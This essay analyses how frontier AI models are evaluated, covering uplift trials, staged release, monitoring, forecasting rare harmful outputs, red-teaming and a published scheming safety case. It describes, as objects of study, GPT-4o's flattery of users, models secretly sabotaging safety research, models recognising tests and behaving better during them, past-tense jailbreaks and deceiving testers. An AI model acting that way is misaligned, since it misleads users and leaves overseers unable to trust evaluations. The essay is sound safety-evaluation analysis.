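The developers predicted that AI would cut the time their work took by 24 percent. It increased that time by 19 percent, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 percent. Even after finishing, the developers believed that AI had saved them 20 percent of their time. Experts in economics and machine learning had predicted savings of 39 and 38 percent, respectively.

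Models already scored very well on programming tests, and two earlier experiments with artificial tasks had found time savings of 56 and 21 percent. In the first, developers wrote a basic web server that had to pass automatic checks. A model has probably seen many such programs in training. The tasks in the 2025 trial came from projects averaging more than a million lines of code, with human reviewers who cared about style and documentation as well as whether the code worked. The trial was much more realistic, but it covered only 16 people and one kind of work. Becker and colleagues warn against applying the result to other settings or later models.

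The follow-up shows how quickly such a trial can become impossible to repeat. In August 2025, METR (2026) began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Tasks took an estimated 18 percent less time with AI for developers from the first trial (interval −38 to +9) and 4 percent less for new recruits (−15 to +9). But METR considers these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, perhaps also because METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

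A trial can understate how much time AI saves if developers leave out tasks that AI would speed up. In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that each take ten hours without AI. AI halves the time for five of them and doesn't help with the rest, so it saves 25 percent of the total time. If the developer leaves four of the five tasks that AI speeds up out of the trial, the measured saving falls to about 8 percent.

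In its February 2026 progress report, METR concluded that newer models do speed developers up materially, though it couldn't establish from the trial by how much. Surveys don't settle the size of the speedup either. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent thought that AI made them three times as fast and multiplied the value of their work by between 1.4 and 2. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, gave the lowest estimates of value.

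The 19 percent slowdown is now mainly of historical interest. The study is still useful because its randomised comparison contradicted test scores, expert forecasts and the users' own impressions, all of which suggested a speedup.

### What trials leave out

Four new frontier models came out while the laboratory trial was running. Setting it up took a team of four more than a year, and it cost $1.9 million. Developers usually have only days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR, therefore suggests running large trials about twice a year, to check whether the quicker tests used in between still predict what people can do.

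Trials can also miss the people who matter most. If one novice in 1,000 has the talent and patience to succeed with a model's help, a group of 77 would have only a 7 percent chance of including such a person. Trained biologists are a more obvious concern, because they can ask better questions and recognise wrong answers. But teams of experts are harder to recruit, and success is harder to define when the task is new research instead of an established procedure. Paid volunteers may also try less hard than somebody with a serious purpose.

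Researchers cannot ethically ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they have to choose between real laboratory work on a harmless substitute and written work on a dangerous target. Hong and colleagues chose laboratory work. They also supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants attempt some stages separately, so even someone who completed every task would not have shown that they could carry out a whole project alone.

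The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial in which novices had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing the 1918 influenza virus, using either Beam, a model awaiting release, or an existing model, Kimi K3. Experts helped design the scoring, and nobody did any laboratory work. The report concludes that, given the small sample and an outlier, neither model offers novices material uplift. But a small sample is a reason to conclude less, and comparing two models can't show what either adds to an internet search. The plans may have been poor enough to support the conclusion on their own.

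*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, recommends that developers state what a trial is too small to detect. It also warns that people assigned to work without AI may use it anyway, at home or through a search engine that now includes it. In the laboratory trial, four of the 76 people in the internet group admitted to using AI occasionally, but excluding them didn't change the conclusions.

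### Watching a released model

After release, a developer can observe skilled users, stubborn users and uses that nobody thought to test. But it is hard to tell what the model caused, because people choose when to use it and what to use it for.

In a staged release, the developer first gives the model to a small group and expands access if nothing goes wrong. Suppose reviewers check 100,000 conversations from the first stage and find no case of a certain harm. By the 3/n bound used for vehicle trials, the harm could still occur as often as three times in 100,000 conversations. If people later hold 100 million conversations a day, that rate would produce 3,000 cases a day. The first users may also be unusually careful or expert.

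Releasing a model in stages helps only if the developer can reverse the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict or withdraw it, but nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and three days later it began to withdraw it. The new version flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI later said that its usual tests had looked good and that the small share of users who tried the model before release seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release. The small trial was realistic, with real users and conversations, but it missed the problem because it measured approval, which flattery tends to raise.

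User complaints can quickly reveal a problem such as absurd praise, because anyone can recognise it. Incident reports work less well when the victim doesn't know that a model was involved, or when the only witness is the person misusing the model. They also don't show how often a problem occurs. Fifty reports in a month could come from 50 cases or 50,000, and a rise may only reflect newspaper coverage.

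Developers can also search for patterns across millions of conversations without staff reading them. In Anthropic's Clio system, a language model summarises each conversation without identifying details, software groups similar summaries, and staff see only descriptions of groups above a minimum size. This can reveal unexpected uses, such as spam produced by many coordinated accounts. The minimum size protects users' privacy but also hides isolated events, and a person planning an attack may leave only one conversation. No analysis of a company's traffic covers what people do after closing the chat, or what they do with a downloaded model on their own computer.

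### Forecasting failures that nobody has seen

Deployment simulation can miss failures that are too rare to appear in the sample. Researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere have tried to forecast these failures from near misses. A model's replies vary, so it may refuse a dangerous request almost every time and still comply once in 100,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines a query's elicitation probability as the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. Developers can often calculate the probability of a specific harmful reply directly from the model, without waiting for it to occur.

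Most of the danger often comes from a few queries with unusually high probabilities. The method measures how the highest probability grows with sample size, then extends the trend.

Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries and finds that the riskiest 1 percent have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest 0.1 percent at least 10⁻⁴. From the worst query in 100 to the worst in 1,000, the exponent shrinks by a third, from −6 to −4. If it shrinks by another third with each further tenfold increase in queries, it will be about −2.7 for the worst query in 10,000 and −1.8 for the worst in 100,000. That last query would produce the harmful reply about 1.7 percent of the time, compared with about 0.01 percent for the worst query in the test.

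To put this in a formula, Jones and colleagues convert each probability p into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that for the highest scores there is often a straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithm of how rare it is. If ψ(n) is the score that one query in n exceeds, then

log(1/n) = aψ(n) + b

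and so

ψ(n) = −(log n + b)/a

(The paper prints the last step with a minus sign before b, apparently by mistake.) The paper estimates a and b from the ten highest test scores, chooses n to match the expected number of queries after release, and converts the score back into a probability.

A model can also be dangerous even if no single query is likely to produce a harmful reply. If each of 100,000 queries has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful reply, the chance of at least one is about 63 percent.

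Jones and colleagues tested the method on model-written requests for instructions for making dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the worst of 90,000, 86 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability, compared with 72 percent across all their settings. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been wrong by a factor of thousands. Most of these misses probably involved tiny probabilities, since the average error in the probability itself was below 0.02.

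The forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest. The difference matters because an underestimate may lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The forecasting method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, though its answers may not predict what it would do.

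The forecast assumes that queries after release come from the same distribution as the test queries, and this is the assumption most likely to fail. Suppose one user in 50,000 knows a trick that makes the model comply half the time. A sample of 1,000 queries has a 98 percent chance of containing no example of the trick, and the trend among ordinary queries would not reveal it. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model. They suggest repeating the forecast with live queries after release, which would help once the trick had begun to spread. They also tested forecasts for at most about a thousand times as many queries as in the sample, whereas a popular model may receive billions of queries a day.

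Later work has tried to make the measurements cheaper and extend them to new queries. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) estimates the risk of each query in a sample and then the chance that a larger set will include at least one above some limit τ. If F(τ) is the share of queries at or below the limit, that chance is

1 − F(τ)ⁿ

for n queries. The calculation is simple once F(τ) is known, but for very rare queries it has to come from extrapolation, and it still describes only the kinds of query that the developer sampled.

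## Whether frontier model evaluations can be compared on the same two scales

Webster and colleagues drew their diagonal of realism and coverage for the robot BERT 2. Replays, uplift trials and other tests of frontier models may fit the same diagonal, depending on how similar they are to tests of robots.

### The case for comparison

Tests of frontier models, like all the robot tests, have a requirement, a system model and a set of cases. When Souly and colleagues tested whether models would sabotage safety research, the requirement was that the model should not secretly do the work badly. The system model was the real language model with an invented colleague and simulated tools. The cases were combinations of research goals, methods and working conditions. In a replay of real conversations, the requirement is the grading instruction for one kind of misbehaviour, the system model is the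 new model continuing an old chat, and the cases are the sampled messages.

Anyone who can identify these three things can place a method on both scales, at least roughly:

| Method | Realism | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Low for a frontier model, because existing proofs concern small models, single components or single prompts | Complete or nearly so for the inputs or replies within the proof's scope, but close to zero for everything users might type |
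| Scenario tests | Medium, because the model is real but testers invent its task and surroundings, and it often recognises the test | Low for ordinary use, and better for rare, severe situations, though only those that testers thought of |
| Replay | High for chat, because everything except the last reply is real, and lower for agents, because another model makes up the tool results | High for common behaviour in recent use, and very low for rare failures and new kinds of use |
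| Uplift trials | High for how people work with the model, and lower for the danger itself, because a harmless task stands in for it | Low, because a trial has at most a couple of hundred people doing one kind of work |
| Monitoring after release | Highest, because the model, users and tools are all real | Potentially high for use that passes through the developer's computers, and none for downloaded copies |

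Monitoring can provide both the most realistic evidence and the most cases, because people hold millions of conversations a day with a popular language model. For robots, by contrast, the most realistic evidence was also the scarcest. But monitoring reveals a model's failures only after they have reached real people.

### A real model in artificial surroundings

Webster and colleagues suggest adding hardware-in-the-loop testing to their diagonal, between simulation and physical experiments. In this kind of testing, engineers connect real hardware to a simulated world, such as a car's brake controller to a computer that simulates the wheels and the road. Webster and colleagues also add live operation at the far end, where users judge the robot by their actual needs rather than by written requirements.

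Most language model tests resemble hardware-in-the-loop tests. Souly and colleagues, for example, ran the actual models and simulated only their surroundings. Running a language model rules out errors in describing it, such as the one in the first formal model of the BERT 2 handover, which wrongly let the robot take repeated sensor readings. Testers can also improve the simulated surroundings and measure the effect. Sonnet 4.5 judged transcripts from the team's improved environment to be less test-like than those from the standard version of Petri in 74 percent of comparisons.

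The analogy requires testers to run the complete product. A language model in use comes with a system prompt, tools, filters and perhaps a memory of earlier conversations, and a test without them examines a different system. Realistic inputs are also harder to produce for a language model. Engineers can reproduce the limited set of signals that a brake controller receives to a known accuracy, but almost any detail of the text given to a language model can reveal that the text comes from a test.

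### A system that reacts to the test

A simulator with poor physics may be too harsh in one case and too lenient in another, so some of its errors cancel out. But if a model recognises tests and behaves better in them, the errors all favour the model. Suppose it misbehaves in 2 percent of real cases but only 0.2 percent of tests. If a tester sees two failures in 1,000 tests, the 95 percent confidence interval has an upper limit of about 0.7 percent. With 200 failures in 100,000 tests, the upper limit falls to 0.23 percent, so the extra coverage makes the tester more certain of a figure that is ten times too low.

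Using several kinds of test may not help either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that if a model follows a single strategy whenever it infers that it is being tested, all the results depend on that inference. Even combined, the results can reveal no more about the model's safety than the strategy does.

Engineers have dealt with this problem before. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to recognise laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them, and researchers exposed the difference by measuring exhaust on the road. People still judged emissions tests by their realism afterwards. Testers of language models can likewise compare a model's behaviour in tests and in real use, then correct for the difference.

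Knowing the direction of the bias can be enough, even without an exact correction. Vishwarupe and colleagues explain that if test conditions make a behaviour more likely than real use does, the rate in the test is an upper limit on the rate in use. A tester can try to create such conditions by adding strong temptations. But a strong temptation may also make the model suspect a test and behave better, so the tester needs evidence about which effect is larger.

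This reply seems sound for work that people already give to models. It is much weaker for situations that exist only in tests, such as a model being asked to help replace itself, because there is no real behaviour to compare with. Realism is still a usable scale, but testers have to measure what the model does in the environment they have built, because inspecting the environment isn't enough to judge how realistic it is.

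### No agreed limits on use

Assessors can measure a car's test coverage against the driving conditions its maker has described, but a general-purpose model may receive almost any request in any language. If one company's tests cover 90 percent of the kinds of conversation its model had last month, and another's cover 90 percent of a list of sabotage scenarios, the two figures can't be compared.

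New uses are a particular problem. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that testing before release cannot anticipate every way a model might fail. Their example is harmful requests that got past a model's safety training when people simply put them in the past tense. A list of test requests written only in the present tense could have looked complete and still missed this failure.

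Robot testers had no complete list of situations either. Engineers chose the 20 situations used to measure coverage of the BERT 2 handover, and they could have chosen others. A developer can likewise limit its claim, for example to coding work inside the company. Webster and colleagues suggest breaking complicated interactions into simpler ones, such as a handover, and a developer could similarly test individual steps of an agent's work, such as deleting a file.

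Steps that are each acceptable may still add up to something harmful, so testers also need cases that run from start to finish. A stated limit means little unless the developer enforces it. Coverage figures can be compared within an enforced limit, but mostly not across products with different limits.

### Hardly any proofs

Almost no safety evidence for whole frontier models falls at the proof end of the diagonal. Bengio and colleagues write that systems in mature safety-critical industries often have to meet numerical reliability thresholds, but that computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantifiable assurances that an AI system will avoid specific harmful behaviours.

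The remaining methods all rely on samples, and Kaur calculates how little a clean sample shows about rare harm. Suppose an assessor is unsure whether a model responds harmfully to a share p of prompts or only half that share. After n independent prompts with no harmful response, the odds in favour of the higher rate are multiplied by

((1 − p)/(1 − p/2))ⁿ

AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 prompts. If p is 1 percent, a clean result cuts the odds about fourteenfold, which is substantial evidence. If p is 0.1 percent, the odds fall by less than a quarter, and if p is one in 100,000, they barely change. Even a clean result on 100,000 prompts wouldn't halve the odds if p were below about 1.4 in 100,000. Kaur concludes that current benchmarks are adequate for common harms but fall short by several orders of magnitude for rare catastrophes.

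Engineers can still prove things about the ordinary software around a model. Suppose an agent can make payments only through a program that rejects any payment that would take the day's total above £100. A proof that the program enforces this limit would cover every instruction the model could send, including ones that no tester would think of. It would not cover harm that stays within the rules, such as bad advice or a fraudulent payment of £90. Such proofs are useful, but they don't show that the model itself is safe.

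Assessors can still compare the other methods despite the shortage of proofs. But they lack the most thorough check that the roboticists had, so they should be more cautious about failures too rare to appear in any sample.

### Adversaries who adapt

Some users look for ways around a language model's safeguards, whereas pedestrians don't study a car's software to find out how to make it crash. If a user posts a trick that works, thousands of people could try it within a day, even though past conversations contained no sign of it.

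For deliberate attacks, it makes more sense to measure coverage over methods of attack, and to ask whether a capable attacker could succeed at all. Developers do this through red-teaming, in which people or programs act as attackers. Kaur shows that this can be far more informative than a fixed list of prompts. Suppose a red team would break an unsafe model 90 percent of the time and a safe one 10 percent of the time. If a single campaign fails to break the model, the odds that it is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. If an unsafe model failed on one prompt in 1,000 and a safe one on one in 2,000, a fixed benchmark would need about 4,400 prompts without a failure to provide as much evidence.

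The strength of the evidence depends on the difference between the team's success rates on safe and unsafe models. If the team would break both equally often, its failure to break a model shows nothing about that model's safety, however high its usual success rate. These numbers are illustrative, and a developer would have to estimate the real ones, perhaps by testing the same team on models with known weaknesses.

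Bengio and colleagues also warn that red-teaming results depend on who is on the team, what instructions they receive, how many attempts they make and which tools the model can use. The team usually has weeks, whereas attackers can keep trying for as long as the model is available and can learn from one another. The two scales therefore work better for accidents than for attacks, because coverage of past use is little help in predicting what a determined attacker will try next.

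### Whether replay escapes the trade-off

Replay is more realistic than a scenario test and covers ordinary use better, so it might seem to avoid the trade-off between realism and coverage. Williams and colleagues write that replay largely reduces coverage to the practical problems of simulating enough conversations and detecting misbehaviour in them.

Part of this advantage comes from conversations that people had with a previous model, with whatever risks that involved. A company releasing its first model has no such conversations to replay, and a company with few users has little to draw on.

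The trade-off also arises with rare events, which even a very large replay can miss. Oversampling risky conversations helps only if the developer knows which ones are risky. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that even oversampling would not be enough to catch failures caused by new abilities that old conversations don't bring out. For example, if a new model is the first that can work unattended for days, last month's chats will contain few requests that test this ability.

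OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a long-running model revealed failures that the company's existing tests had missed, and that it paused access while it improved the model and its safeguards. Replay has removed most of the trade-off between realism and coverage for common misbehaviour in chat, but for rare events and new abilities, developers still have to choose between invented scenarios and cautious live use.

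### A published safety case

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro shows how hard it can be to place real evidence on the two scales. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing its own goals. To do so, a model would need to match the best humans at avoiding detection and have at least basic awareness of its situation. DeepMind used tests on stand-in tasks to argue that Gemini lacked at least one of these abilities.

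*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers praised the safety case's clarity but found that it had no system model. They couldn't tell whether "AI model" meant the language model alone or included its tools, memory and safeguards. They also couldn't tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Without these details, nobody can say how realistic the tests were or what share of the intended use they covered.

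DeepMind's way of combining its evidence also has a weakness. Showing that the model lacks either ability is enough only if severe harm requires both, so the two lines of evidence depend on the same assumption. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an assessor is 90 percent confident that the model lacks each ability. If the doubts are independent, the assessor can be 99 percent confident that it lacks at least one. But if the assessor is only 80 percent sure that severe harm requires both, the argument justifies about 79 percent confidence in its conclusion.

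Barrett and colleagues doubt the assumption. They point to the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024, which crashed about 8.5 million computers, and to a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, which cost more than $460 million. Neither involved stealth. The Knight Capital loss falls below the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold for severe harm, but the CrowdStrike losses exceeded it in the UK alone. Both cases show that a single change can cause enormous damage after passing ordinary checks, though because they were accidents, they don't show how easily a model could carry out deliberate sabotage.

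*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), which summarises the review, reports that the stand-in tests also provided only weak support for the claims about actual deployment. It was unclear whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide whether to release the model or had written it as research. Feakins (2026) argues more generally in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that safety cases for frontier AI should draw on methods from industries with long experience of them, such as aerospace and nuclear power.

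### Official guidance

Bengio and colleagues use the term "evaluation gap" for the difference between pre-release test results and real-world behaviour. In one study they cite, models trained to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, while their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

The *International AI Safety Report* lists field-testing as a complement to model evaluations, and safety cases as a way to organise evidence. It also describes layers of safeguards, each of which can stop harm that another misses. This works best when the layers fail independently, but Bengio and colleagues warn that apparently separate AI models may share weaknesses. A developer that uses similar models to run a test, grade it and monitor the released product could easily miss the same problem at all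 three stages. Vishwarupe and colleagues complain that the report identifies the evaluation gap but gives no method for deciding which safety claims still hold despite it.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is more specific. Developers can voluntarily follow it to comply with the AI Act, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The Commission was due to begin enforcing the Act's rules for general-purpose AI models on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

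The Code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require evaluations to have external validity, meaning that the results must be good enough to serve as "a proxy for model behaviour outside the evaluation environment". Developers can show this by documenting the test environment, how it differs from the real world and how diverse it is. The differences concern realism, and diversity is a rough form of coverage, so this documentation in effect addresses both scales, though the Code sets no minimum for either.

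Several of the Code's other rules are relevant to the objections to comparison. Developers must reduce the risk that a model deceives its testers, and must give it the tools it is expected to have in use. Their testers must be as good at drawing out dangerous abilities as the attackers the developers are worried about. The Code also names four risks that every developer must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. This list partly determines what evaluations should cover, although each heading could include any number of cases.

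Developers combine their evaluations with monitoring after release and other information, such as incident records and expert interviews. They then estimate how likely and severe each harm is. The estimate can be a range of percentages or a word such as "moderate". The Code gives no formula for weighing one kind of evidence against another.

Developers must also add a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment and takes into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Few could quantify this accuracy. OpenAI can for some behaviours, because it compared its replay forecasts with what happened after release. But that record covers everyday misbehaviour in chat, and nobody has a comparable record for the four risks that the Code names.
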